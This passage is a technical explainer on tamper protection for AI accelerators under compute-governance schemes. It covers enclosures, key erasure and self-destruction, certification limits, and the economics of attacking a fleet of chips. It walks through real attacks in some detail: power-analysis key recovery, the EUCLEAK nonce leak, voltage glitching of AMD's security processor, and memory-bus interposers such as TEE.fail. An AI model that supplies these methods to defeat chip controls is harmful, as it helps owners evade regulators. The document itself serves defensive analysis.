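Radio sensing monitors the whole space inside an enclosure. A transmitter sends out radio waves, and a receiver records how they reflect off the walls and components. Inserting a tool or moving a wall changes the pattern. Petrie and Aarne caution that tests of the prototype they cite used only metal probes, so it might miss a plastic or glass tool. Fans and flowing coolant could also disturb the pattern, which would make the method harder to use around a working accelerator.

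Attackers can try to disable the sensors, for instance by exposing them to extreme temperatures or disturbing the power supply. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding detectors for radiation, laser light, voltage spikes, temperature and rapid temperature changes. They would let several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by cutting one wire. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the protections also monitor one another, which would prevent an attacker from taking the system apart and studying each part separately.

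### Making a key from the enclosure

An active sensor needs power, so an attacker who manages to cut it can open the enclosure undetected. An enclosure PUF avoids this problem by deriving a key from the enclosure's wall. No two enclosures have exactly the same electrical properties, even from the same production line. When the power comes on, a circuit inside measures these properties, derives the key from them, much as an SRAM PUF does from its memory cells, and uses it to decrypt the stored secrets. If someone drilled through the wall while the power was off, the measurements no longer match and the circuit can't recover the key.

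B-TREPID, which Vincent Immler and colleagues published in 2018, is an envelope of this kind and needs no battery. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Immler, describe how such an enclosure can also protect a running device. After the circuit recovers the key, it switches to monitoring the wall and erases the key and all decrypted data if it detects an intrusion. This matters because recovering a key may take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, while some attacks require a response within about a millisecond.

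The designer must also decide how many measurement errors the circuit should correct. It has to correct some, because temperature and age change the wall's properties and honest owners would otherwise lose their keys. But if it corrects too many, it may also correct the changes caused by a small hole and fail to detect the hole. One safeguard would be to check where the errors occur, since heat should affect most of the wall, whereas a drill affects a few neighbouring sections.

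An enclosure PUF protects only what its key encrypts. If that is the chip's signing key, an intruder still has a working accelerator, but it can't send valid reports. To stop the accelerator from working, the designer has to encrypt something it can't run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that firmware is the same on many chips, so an attacker needs to obtain it only once to unlock them all. An employee of the manufacturer could leak it, or an attacker could read it from a working chip, as Tajik and colleagues did with the FPGA's design.

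Settings that differ from chip to chip would be harder to replace. Accelerators have calibration values that, for example, adjust their memory connections for small manufacturing differences. If the only copy was encrypted under the enclosure's key, an intruder would have to work out new values for every chip. The protection this offers depends on how difficult the calibration is. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker who had acquired the manufacturer's calibration procedure.

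### Evidence, erasure and destruction

A tamper-evident enclosure is probably quicker to develop than one that responds to an attack, because it needs neither a battery nor a way to disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using seals and round-the-clock cameras, as is done to monitor nuclear materials. They acknowledge that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to defeat those on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. Putting several different seals on each enclosure would make this even harder.

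Where inspectors can't visit, the enclosure has to respond by itself.

| Response to an intrusion | What the intruder gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the signing key | A working accelerator that can't send valid reports | Doesn't prevent further use |
| Erase a key needed to start the accelerator | An accelerator that can't load its firmware or settings | The intruder may obtain them elsewhere |
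| Program thousands of antifuses across the die | A permanently inoperable accelerator | The designer must build it into the die |
| Discharge capacitors into sensitive circuits | A chip with burnt-out transistors | A false alarm destroys the accelerator |
| Ignite a reactive layer on the die | A chip with melted wiring | Still experimental |

Erasing the keys is the established approach. Some commercial hardware security modules already do it, and it is often sufficient to keep data from a thief. In governance, it works well for reporting schemes, provided the regulator notices when a chip stops reporting. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator regularly send a signed message that all is well, and that someone investigate when one does not arrive.

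Licensing schemes require more, because the intruder wants the accelerator rather than its data. Of the destructive options, capacitors seem the easiest to add to existing accelerators, because they need no change to the die. They would charge during normal operation and release their energy when the sensors detected an intrusion. Antifuses would do more thorough damage. The designer would spread thousands or millions of them through the chip, whose circuits would work only while the antifuses stayed blank. Another option is a reactive layer of nanothermite, tiny particles that produce intense heat when a small electric pulse ignites them.

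These responses must all happen before the intruder can interrupt them. A capacitor that discharges through a single wire is useless if the intruder can cut that wire first, so the same enclosure has to protect the sensors, the stored energy and the connection to the die.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power chips. But an accelerator such as NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and an enclosure that traps it will destroy the chip.

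One option is to put the wall between the die and its cooler. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

ΔT = P × t / (k × A),

where P is the heat passing through the layer, t its thickness, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. Take a sheet of ordinary plastic 0.1 mm thick over a chip with an area of 16 cm². Plastic has a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so at 1,200 watts the difference would be

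1,200 × 0.0001 / (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375 °C.

A mesh inside a flexible plastic foil may suit a low-power security module, but it can't cover the hot face of an accelerator because no chip could survive the temperature rise the plastic would cause. Silicon conducts heat roughly 750 times better than the plastic, and a layer of the same thickness would add only half a degree, so a mesh built on silicon might work.

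The alternative is to enclose the cooler as well, but then air or liquid has to pass through the wall, and an attacker could insert tools through the same openings. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe. Radio sensors could detect changes to the foam. For liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside through a heat exchanger in the wall, so that no pipe would cross the boundary.

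Repairs are easier to arrange for small enclosures. If 5 per cent of accelerators failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 0.95^72 ≈ 2.5 per cent chance of a year without a failure. Opening the rack for every repair would give the owner repeated access to the other 71 accelerators unless an inspector was present. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators and leaving broken ones in place. Using spares works better where accelerators communicate through central switches, as in NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, than in the grids of Google's accelerators, where one failure disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

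Large enclosures are quicker to develop because they can follow standard rack dimensions and don't need to fit a particular accelerator closely. But an attacker who opened one would reach every accelerator inside. Petrie and Aarne also consider putting a small enclosure around the chip and a larger one around that, so that an attacker would have to get bulky equipment through the outer one before starting on the inner one.

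Smugglers also often divert chips in transit, when the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying power throughout the journey, much as shippers keep some goods refrigerated. A battery inside the enclosure could also power the sensors if they use very little. At 0.1 milliwatts, a 10-watt-hour battery would last 11 years, but at 10 milliwatts only six weeks. If the enclosure treats a flat battery as an attack, a delay at customs could destroy a shipment, but otherwise an attacker can wait for the battery to run out. An enclosure PUF avoids this dilemma.

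False alarms limit how drastic the response can be. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every 100 years on average, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would have about two a week. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare alarms could interrupt training on large clusters. If every alarm destroyed an accelerator, the owner would lose 1 per cent of the cluster each year, or about 5 per cent over five years. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would ordinarily be a significant burden, and that an increase of 5 per cent would be one where regulations required the hardware.

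A less drastic response to weak signals could reduce these losses. The accelerator might pause and signal that it needs inspection if one sensor gave an unusual reading, and destroy itself only if several did. An attacker would then try to defeat all but one of the sensors.

### What security certificates cover

A regulator could ask manufacturers for an independent security certificate, such as one under FIPS 140-3. This US government standard covers cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that hold keys and perform cryptographic operations. At Level 4, the highest of its four levels, a module must detect penetration of its protective envelope from any direction and immediately erase unprotected secrets. It must also withstand or respond to abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers can use to disrupt its operation.

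Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no publicly reported break of these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The manufacturers publish little about how the protections work. This secrecy may slow attackers, but it also makes it hard for a foreign government to judge whether a device is trustworthy.

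Level 4 covers the secure element better than the accelerator. A module can earn the rating by erasing its keys, even if the accelerator beside it keeps working. The certificate doesn't show that a usage meter counts correctly or that an owner can't bypass a licence check outside the module's boundary. O'Gara and colleagues propose a version of the standard for AI hardware that adds requirements for high-performance chips and for side channels, the unintended signals that can reveal a key without anyone opening the chip.

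Common Criteria, an international scheme widely used for smart cards, is more flexible. The manufacturer writes a document that defines the product, the threats and the security claims, or follows a template for that type of product. An accredited laboratory then checks the claims. The Evaluation Assurance Levels, from 1 to 7, describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean a stronger defence. In a separate part of the evaluation, the laboratory assesses how capable an attacker the product can resist, based on the attacker's time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the design.

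Readers can learn little from a security certificate without checking which threats it covers. A product can pass at a high level even if its documentation lists an honest owner or a guarded room among the assumptions. For an accelerator, a regulator would want a certification template that treats the owner as an attacker who can destroy many chips while practising. The template would also have to cover the connections between the secure element, the meters and the computing cores.

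Testing also estimates how much effort an attack requires, but doesn't rule the attack out. Infineon said independent tests had considered the type of attack Tarnovsky used and found that it would take a very high level of skill. The Trusted Computing Group said it had never claimed a physical attack was impossible for someone with enough time, equipment, knowledge and money.

### Attackers with the resources of a state

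Petrie and Aarne judge from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that a nation state could probably compromise them. They also mention rumours of more advanced protections in private US government projects. They attribute the attacker's advantage to hardware security favouring offence more than cryptography does. A longer key can make a mathematical attack infeasible on any budget, whereas a thicker wall or another sensor adds one more engineering problem for the attacker to solve.

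O'Gara and colleagues could not estimate how much it would cost a state to open each additional device after learning how to open the first. That cost depends partly on how much of the work the attacker can automate. If a team needed a full day for each enclosure, ten teams would take 1,000 working days to open 10,000. A single machine that opened one every ten minutes and ran continuously would finish in about ten weeks. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could raise the cost of attacks on this scale by encasing components in materials that are hard to machine.

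## Side channels, induced faults and memory-bus attacks

An attacker can sometimes learn a chip's key without opening the chip. A chip's power draw, radio emissions and processing time all depend slightly on the data it is processing. Engineers call these unintended signals side channels. An attacker can also briefly disturb the power supply so that the chip makes a mistake, or record the data that a large processor exchanges with its memory chips. Petrie and Aarne set a stricter requirement for resisting non-invasive attacks like these than for resisting invasive ones, because non-invasive attacks are easier to repeat on many chips.

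### How power draw reveals a key

A transistor uses energy when it switches, so a chip may draw slightly more power when it writes the byte 11111111 than when it writes 00000000. The difference is usually too small to see in one measurement, but it shows up in a comparison of thousands.

In the cipher AES with a 128-bit key, the chip combines each byte p of the input with one byte k of the key and looks up the result in a public table S to get an intermediate value, v = S(p ⊕ k). An attacker who knows the inputs can guess k, compute v for each input, and count the 1 bits in v to predict the power draw. The predictions rise and fall with the measurements if the guess is right, but the table scrambles predictions from a wrong guess, so they match only by chance. The attacker tries all 256 possible values of k and keeps the one whose predictions have the highest correlation with the measurements.

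The key has 16 bytes, and the attacker can test each one separately. That makes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 2^128 for a search of the whole key.

### How many measurements an attack needs

A recording of the power draw during one computation is called a trace. If the correct guess has a correlation of ρ with the measurements, the attacker needs about

N ≈ 3 + 8 (z / ln((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)))²

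traces. The formula comes from a standard result in statistics. If r is a correlation measured from N traces, then ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)) has a nearly normal error with variance 1/(N − 3). The gap between the right guess and a wrong one has twice that variance. The formula gives the N at which the expected gap equals z standard deviations.

With z = 3.719, the right guess has a 99.99 per cent chance of beating any particular wrong guess. A correlation of 0.1 then requires about 2,750 traces, and a correlation of 0.01 about 277,000. For small correlations ρ, the number of traces N is close to 28/ρ², so a correlation one-tenth as large requires a hundred times as many traces. A chip that performs 1,000 encryptions per second produces 277,000 traces in less than five minutes.

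These figures slightly understate the work required. Each key byte has 255 wrong guesses, so the chance that one of them ranks first can be as high as 2.5 per cent. An attacker can collect more traces or try the next-ranked guesses for a few bytes.

### Noise, masking and limits on use

Designers can bury the signal in noise, for example by running dummy operations at the same time. Even if the attacker's predictions are perfect, the correlation can't exceed

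ρ = 1 / √(1 + noise variance / signal variance).

When noise dominates a side-channel measurement, doubling the noise amplitude quadruples the number of traces an attacker needs. An accelerator's computing cores produce a lot of electrical noise, but its owner can leave them idle while measuring the secure element.

Masking changes the values the chip handles by splitting each one into random shares. Before computing with a value v, the chip draws a random mask m and works with two shares, m and v ⊕ m. Each share on its own is random, so neither correlates with v. The attacker has to measure both shares in every trace and combine the measurements, which also combines their noise. If each share leaks its number of 1s and both measurements are equally noisy, the correlation for an 8-bit value falls from ρ to ρ²/√8.

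| Correlation without masking | Traces without masking | Traces with masking | Time to record the masked traces at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 3,500 | 3.5 seconds |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 2.2 million | 37 minutes |
| 0.01 | 277,000 | 22 billion | 8 months |

Masking therefore adds much more protection on a noisy chip than on a quiet one, where it adds little. The table also applies only if the chip keeps the two shares separate. If the chip writes one over the other in the same register, the power draw can depend on both at once, which removes most of the protection.

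Limits on key use can keep an attacker from collecting N traces, though they do not change N. If a chip replaces a key after 1,000 uses, an attack succeeds with the same confidence only when the correlation is at least 0.165. A chip that signs one location report a day would take seven and a half years to produce 2,750 traces. The chip has to enforce the limit itself, with a counter or clock that the owner can't reset. Otherwise, the owner can request as many signatures as the attack needs.

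The device secret needs a different kind of limit, one on its inputs, because correlation attacks rely on inputs that vary. Caliptra always combines its device secret with the same fixed label, so restarting the chip repeats the same computation. This helps an attacker average out noise but provides no new inputs to compare. The basic DICE scheme is more exposed because it combines the secret with a hash of the next program, and an owner could change that input at every start by loading a different program. At three seconds per restart, collecting 2,750 traces would take about 2.3 hours. A chip can prevent this by checking the program's signature before it uses the secret, which limits the owner to firmware versions that the manufacturer has signed.

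### EUCLEAK and the one-time number

Signatures have a weakness that doesn't require thousands of traces. For each elliptic-curve signature, the chip picks a secret random number k and uses it once. (Cryptographers call this a nonce too, but unlike the nonces that verifiers send, it must remain secret.) The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. The chip computes r from k, and then

s = k⁻¹ (h + r d) mod n,

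where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange this equation to get the private key:

d = (s k − h) r⁻¹ mod n.

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab found a way to learn k from Infineon's security chips. The chips computed k⁻¹, the inverse of k, with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose number and length depend on the values involved. Roche measured the timing of the steps with an electromagnetic probe held close to the chip.

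Infineon had tried to hide k by multiplying it by a random mask before the inversion, but Roche explains in *EUCLEAK* that the mask had only 32 bits. The timing revealed the masked number, which left only 4.3 billion possible masks to try. Each mask gives a candidate for k that an attacker can check against the public value r, so an ordinary computer can find the right k.

Roche needed physical access to the chip, but only for a few minutes of measurements. According to the vulnerability record, GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), the attack also requires expensive equipment. The record lists two affected product lines from Yubico, a maker of login devices: YubiKey 5 tokens with firmware before version 5.7.0, and YubiHSM 2 modules, which are small hardware security modules, with firmware before 2.4.0. Other products that use the Infineon library may also be affected. If an issuer had kept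 its licence-signing key in a YubiHSM 2, an employee alone with the module for a few minutes could have copied the key and left the module working.

NCC Group, a security consultancy, reproduced the attack on request in late 2024 (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*), so the result probably didn't depend on special skill at NinjaLab. Infineon corrected its library, but YubiKeys that customers already own can't receive new firmware.

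The usual remedy is constant-time code, which performs the same steps in the same order whatever the secret is. To invert k, for example, a chip can raise it to the power n − 2 modulo n through a fixed sequence of multiplications. Constant-time code removes differences in timing but not in power draw, so designers normally combine it with masking.

Infineon's chips passed repeated Common Criteria evaluations while the flaw was in the library. They were also small, specialised circuits, which are supposed to be the easiest hardware to get right. A regulator who relies on a certified secure element therefore still needs a plan in case someone finds a flaw in it.

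### Forcing AMD's security processor to accept a false key

Fault injection makes a chip malfunction at a chosen moment. If a processor's voltage drops too low for an instant, it may skip an instruction or get the wrong result from a comparison. A check that should stop the chip if two values differ may then let it continue.

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) used this method against AMD's server processors, which can encrypt the memory of a customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company's administrators can't read it. A small security processor on the same die manages the encryption keys and signs attestation reports. It has its own memory and starts from boot code that nobody can change.

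When the security processor starts, the boot code loads AMD's public key from a flash chip on the circuit board, hashes it and compares the result with a hash in permanent memory. It then uses the key to check the signature on the rest of the firmware. The researchers put their own public key in the flash chip, along with firmware they had signed. They lowered the voltage during the comparison until the boot code accepted their key.

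The processor sets its voltage by sending commands to a regulator on the circuit board. The regulator also accepted false commands from a microcontroller that cost about $30, so the researchers did not need to build a power supply. The only other equipment was a flash programmer that cost about $12. The attack worked on one processor from each of the three generations that supported the encryption feature at the time.

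After a failed attempt, the researchers only had to restart the chip, and they could make just over 1,100 attempts an hour. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, an attack would take less than an hour on average. If the boot code made the comparison twice, after an unpredictable delay, and the attack defeated each check independently with that same probability, the average would rise to about 38 days. The chip could also lock itself after too many failed starts, although an owner with unreliable power might then lose an expensive processor.

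### Why a firmware update was no cure

Once their own firmware was running on the security processor, the researchers could extract its endorsement keys, which sign attestation reports. They published signatures over the title of their paper, and anyone can check these signatures against the public keys on AMD's servers.

AMD had already prepared for stolen keys. Its older endorsement keys never changed, so a newer version of the encryption feature derived the signing key from the firmware's version numbers and secrets in the chip's fuses. After a firmware update, the chip would sign with a new key, and verifiers could reject the old one. This protects against an attacker who has stolen only one version's key. But Buhren and Krachenfels extracted the seeds from which the chip derives these keys, and could then compute a valid key for any combination of firmware versions, including future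 ones.

An update could not fix the faulty check either, because the check was in the permanent boot code. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement about the attack.

The attack shows a drawback of permanent boot code, though such code has the advantage that nobody can secretly replace it. It also shows that the harm from a fault depends on what the chip can still read afterward. The false firmware started early enough to reach the fused secrets. Under DICE, the same fault would have let altered firmware run, but the firmware would have received different keys.

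### Skipping a check and extracting a key

The AMD attack bypassed a check and then extracted a key. Many fault attacks only bypass a check, and how much that helps an owner depends on whether the chip is meant to report or to enforce.

| | Skipping a check | Extracting a key |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Only on the chip that the attacker disturbs | On any computer |
| How long it lasts | Until the chip restarts or repeats the check | As long as verifiers accept the key |
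| Effect on a reporting scheme | Altered firmware runs, but the chip may still report its true hash | The attacker can sign any report |
| Effect on a licensing scheme | The accelerator runs without a licence | None, if the chip stores only the issuer's public key |

One successful fault at startup may be enough to defeat a licence check in firmware. The owner could load firmware without the check and then leave the accelerator running for months. Petrie and Aarne accept that secure boot doesn't fully resist physical attacks.

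*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* relies partly on the number of separate security blocks, because an attacker would have to fool thousands of them. This may offer less protection than it seems to. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, a voltage drop reaches all of them, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting a false licence on each attempt. Blocks that have accepted one keep their allowance while the attacker tries again with the others. Fooling a single block takes 1,000 attempts on average, and fooling all 10,000 takes only about 9,800, or less than three hours at one attempt per second.

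Two of the paper's other countermeasures therefore matter more than the number of blocks. The first is to run the critical check at a random time in each block, so that a single voltage drop coincides with few of the checks. If this reduced the chance per block to one in a million, the attack would take almost four months and yield a single licence period. The second is a glitch detector, a small circuit that detects abnormal voltages and resets the block's allowance to zero. Each detected attempt would then erase all the attacker's earlier successes.

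Glitch detectors are harder to tune on an accelerator than on a smart card. The supply voltage dips in normal operation when thousands of cores start work at once, and a detector that flagged these dips as an attack would interrupt an honest owner's training run. A detector that tolerates them would also miss deliberate dips of similar size. Lasers can also cause faults, in a spot too small for a detector elsewhere in the block to register, though the attacker would then have to target each block separately.

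### Recording what a processor sends to memory

A secure element can keep its data in its own small memory, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a server processor has to protect whole virtual machines that may need hundreds of gigabytes. The processor therefore has to store customer data in ordinary memory modules on the circuit board, and it encrypts the data before sending it there.

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC published *TEE.fail*, an attack on this encryption. They placed an interposer between the processor and a memory module to record the traffic. They built their equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attack worked on servers with DDR5, the current generation of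 memory, and recent processors from both Intel and AMD.

The interposer can't decrypt the traffic, but an attacker can still learn some of its contents because the encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so the attacker can recognise a value that has appeared there before. If they can work out what it was the first time, they know what it is now.

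That is enough to steal a signing key. To compute a signature, the processor multiplies a point on the elliptic curve by the one-time number k. It saves time by first preparing a table of small multiples of the point, then processing k a few bits at a time. With groups of four bits, for example, the table would have 16 entries, and the processor would select an entry 64 times for a 256-bit number. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the processor filled the table. They then matched the entries it selected against this list to learn k group by group. With k and a single signature, they calculated the private key using the same equation as in EUCLEAK.

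On an AMD server, Chuang and colleagues extracted keys even from the constant-time signature code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. AMD had added a feature that hides the encrypted data from other software on the server, but the feature can't hide signals that travel across the circuit board.

On Intel's processors, the researchers obtained the provisioning certification key, which Intel's software uses to certify a machine's attestation keys. They could then certify their own keys and sign reports about software that had never run inside a TEE. The machine they took the key from had all its security updates, and Intel's system rated it fully trustworthy.

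### A borrowed GPU report

A customer who rents a protected GPU receives two attestations, one from the server's processor and one from the GPU. The processor's TEE starts the software, connects to the GPU and collects the GPU's signed report.

Chuang and colleagues combined a false processor report with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. The verifier accepted both, although the workload was running without protection. They demonstrated this on an application that hosted programming notebooks and an interface to a language model, both built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network.

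The researchers did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU. The GPU's report was true, and its signature proved which GPU had sent it. But the verifier relied on the processor to confirm that this GPU was doing the work, and the researchers could forge that confirmation. An accelerator owner could use the same weakness to deceive a regulator. If the regulator relied on the server's processor to link the reports to the work, one compliant GPU could supply genuine reports for a server whose other GPUs were training an undeclared model.

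The researchers also stole a key that was not used for attestation. Secret Network, a blockchain service, protected its users' data with one master key that all its participating machines held inside Intel TEEs. The researchers used the interposer to read one machine's private key, which gave them the master key without attacking Intel's attestation software. Protecting only the attestation key better would therefore leave other secrets in the same memory exposed.

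### Battering RAM and WireTap

TEE.fail came a few weeks after two other memory attacks (The Hacker News, 2025). One of them, WireTap, recorded memory traffic on older servers with DDR4 memory and recovered an attestation key for SGX, Intel's older type of TEE. Intel (2025) described TEE.fail as bringing a dictionary of encrypted and unencrypted values to DDR5 servers.

Battering RAM also interferes with the traffic. Its interposer can make two addresses lead to the same place in memory (aliasing), which lets an attacker save an encrypted value and put it back later. The processor decrypts the old value correctly and can't detect the substitution, because the encryption doesn't record when the value was written. The same method would let an owner restore an old usage count if a reporting scheme kept the count in ordinary memory.

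Earlier versions of Intel's SGX, for desktop computers, could have detected this. They gave each piece of data a changing counter, so the same data looked different each time and an old copy failed the check. The counters take up space and slow the processor, and these versions could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped the counters in its server processors to raise the limit to a terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues, who call for research into encryption that can detect old copies and also protect that much memory.

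### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD both say that their TEEs were never meant to resist this kind of attack. After TEE.fail, Intel repeated that physical attacks on memory are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations.

To counter Battering RAM, Intel recommends an integrity mode that adds protection against aliasing. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. But it doesn't stop every memory-bus attack, because TEE.fail only reads the traffic, and the processors it broke include the fifth-generation Xeon. Chuang and colleagues reported in a 2026 poster that Intel has also indicated it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors through an update. They expect memory interposers to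 remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

Services that depend on TEEs have since started to check where the processors are. Some now require evidence that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, and some are preparing lists of individual processors they accept. Intel supports this approach and suggests that a platform's owners identify themselves through its certificates, so that customers can judge who has physical access.

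This helps a customer who trusts a large cloud company, but not a regulator who suspects the chip's owner. It is also circular if the regulator wants to use the chip's signature as evidence of its location, because the location is then needed to show that the signature is genuine. The evidence of location would need to come from another source, such as an inspector.

### Secure elements and large processors

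The attacks had different kinds of targets, and only some of them bear directly on a secure element for an accelerator.

| Attack | Where the secret was in use | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| EUCLEAK | An isolated secure element | Its signing key |
| AMD voltage fault | A security processor inside a large server chip, with its own memory | A skipped check, then the chip's endorsement keys |
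| WireTap | A large processor with ordinary memory | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | A large processor with ordinary memory | Attestation keys and other private keys |
| Battering RAM | A large processor with ordinary memory | The ability to alter and replay protected data |

The three memory attacks would not work on a secure element that keeps every secret and intermediate value inside its own circuit, because there is no external memory traffic to record. Their interposers also would not fit a data-centre accelerator's main memory, which sits in the same package as the die and has no socket. But the link between a separate secure element and its accelerator would still be exposed.

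AMD's security processor falls between the two groups. It has its own memory, so a memory interposer could not have read its keys, but it took its power from a regulator on the circuit board and its firmware from an external flash chip. A secure element on an accelerator die could share both weaknesses. Its designer could add an internal regulator and a dedicated glitch detector, which would take up little space.

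EUCLEAK is the closest match, and it required the most expensive equipment of the attacks with a known price range. This fits the view that secure elements are harder to break than TEEs, though one flaw is weak evidence. The comparison favours designs in which the secure element, or the accelerator itself, measures and signs what it reports. If the server's processor has to confirm which program is running or which accelerator is doing the work, the report is only as reliable as that processor, and an attacker can forge the processor's signature with equipment costing less than $1,000.

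## What one extracted key is worth across a fleet

The attacks on Infineon, AMD and Intel hardware each succeeded on a few machines in a laboratory. An owner who wants to train a large model in secret needs thousands of accelerators, so the harm from one successful attack depends on how much it helps the owner compromise the rest. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who wants confidential data may need to compromise only one device, while an attacker who wants to avoid licensing may have to modify thousands or millions.

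### What the attacker gets

An attacker who extracts one chip's device secret can impersonate that chip. An owner could use the secret to make that accelerator look idle, or to run a decoy in Singapore while the accelerator works elsewhere. To hide a second accelerator, the owner would have to extract that chip's secret too.

A thief who extracts a shared key can use it against every chip that relies on it. The key could be a symmetric key that the manufacturer put in every chip, or the master key it used to derive each chip's secret. No accelerator contains the issuer's signing key, but a thief who obtained it could license every chip that accepts the issuer's signature, including smuggled ones. The thief couldn't use it to forge a chip's reports.

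An attacker may also come away with a method that makes the next chip easier, as Zonenberg and colleagues did with antifuses.

| What the attacker obtains | Chips affected | Work for each further chip |
|---|---|---|
| One device secret | One | Another extraction |
| A shared or master key | Every chip that depends on it | Almost none |
| The issuer's signing key | Every chip that accepts its licences | Almost none |
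| A physical method | Any chip of the same design | One repetition, faster with practice |
| A firmware flaw | Every chip running the flawed version | Almost none, until the manufacturer fixes it |

The difference between unique and shared keys is even larger if reading a key destroys the chip. If each accelerator checks licences with its own symmetric key, an attacker who destroys one to read its key can make licences only for that destroyed chip. A shared key would let the attacker make licences for all the other chips. An extracted reporting key has some value in both cases, because the attacker can use it on a laptop to keep signing reports for the destroyed accelerator.

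Ansari considers supply-chain tampering by states a more serious threat than their attacks on finished chips, because a backdoor inserted during design, fabrication or packaging spreads to a whole production run. Both *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommend checking a random sample of manufactured chips against the approved design. If every chip has the backdoor, any sample will contain it, but inspectors still have to recognise it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that helps design an enclosure and leaves it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack.

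### The cost of attacking 10,000 chips

Let F be the cost of developing an attack, c the cost of applying it to each chip, and v the gain from each chip. An attack on n chips then costs

F + c·n

and yields v·n. It pays if v is greater than c and n is greater than F / (v − c).

The cost c has to include the chips that the attacker ruins. If each attempt takes w dollars of laboratory work and succeeds with probability s, and each failure destroys a chip that cost p, then every success costs on average

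c = w/s + p × (1 − s)/s.

The following inputs are illustrative. A smuggler buys locked accelerators for $30,000 each, and each would be worth $50,000 unlocked, so v is $20,000. The attack extracts the symmetric key that the chip uses to check licences and leaves the chip working. Development costs $5 million, each attempt costs $4,000, and 80 per cent of attempts succeed. With a different key in each chip,

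c = 4,000/0.8 + 30,000 × 0.2/0.8 = $12,500.

If all the chips share one key, the $5 million covers the single extraction the attacker needs. Loading a forged licence into each chip then costs perhaps $10.

| | A different key in each chip | One shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Development, F | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost per chip, c | $12,500 | $10 |
| Total cost for 10,000 chips | $130 million | $5.1 million |
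| Gain, v·n | $200 million | $200 million |
| Profit | $70 million | $194.9 million |
| Smallest profitable attack | about 670 chips | about 250 chips |

Unique keys alone don't prevent this attack, but they let the designer make it unprofitable. If better protection lowers the success rate from 80 to 50 per cent, c rises to $38,000 and the attacker loses money on every chip. Doubling the development cost to $10 million would reduce the original profit by only $5 million. With a shared key, the development cost F is the only real obstacle, and even if it rose tenfold to $50 million, the attack would be profitable from about 2,500 chips.

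The calculation treats c as fixed, but teams improve with practice. If the cost per chip fell by 15 per cent each time the number of chips attacked doubled, an attack that cost $100,000 on the first chip would cost about $11,500 on the ten-thousandth. A government may also value the chips far above their market price, so a design that makes smuggling unprofitable might not deter it.

Researchers disagree about how high c is for a state. Ansari judges that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable attackers, but doesn't give a cost. Petrie and Aarne consider the cost of each further device difficult to estimate. They say it depends on factors including the success rate, the available equipment and the time for each modification, and they think a state could set up a systematic process for disabling the protections.

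Ansari's judgement seems most convincing for a design with thousands of security blocks, each of which an attacker must edit precisely. It is less convincing for a single licence check that an attacker can skip with a voltage pulse, since Buhren and Krachenfels did something similar on AMD's processors with equipment costing less than $50.

### Noticing a copied identity

A device registry lists each public key once, so two devices using the same key are a sign of copying. Copying would be easier to notice if each report included a counter that the chip raises by one every time it signs. If report number 812 arrives twice with different contents, two devices are using the key. An issuer can also look for an accelerator that needs one licence a week but requests two.

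Location checks can reveal copies too. Suppose a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds and, an hour later, answers one in Frankfurt just as fast. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light, the chip was within 750 km of each city. The cities are about 10,000 km apart, so no aircraft could have moved it in time. IAPS warns that someone who controls a landmark can falsify the measured delays, so a regulator should confirm such a result with other landmarks before accusing the owner.

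These checks work well if the thief and the owner are different people, because the genuine chip keeps reporting. But an owner who copies their own chip's key can keep the original off the network and use the decoy to send every report on time, so the registry receives one report from one place, as expected.

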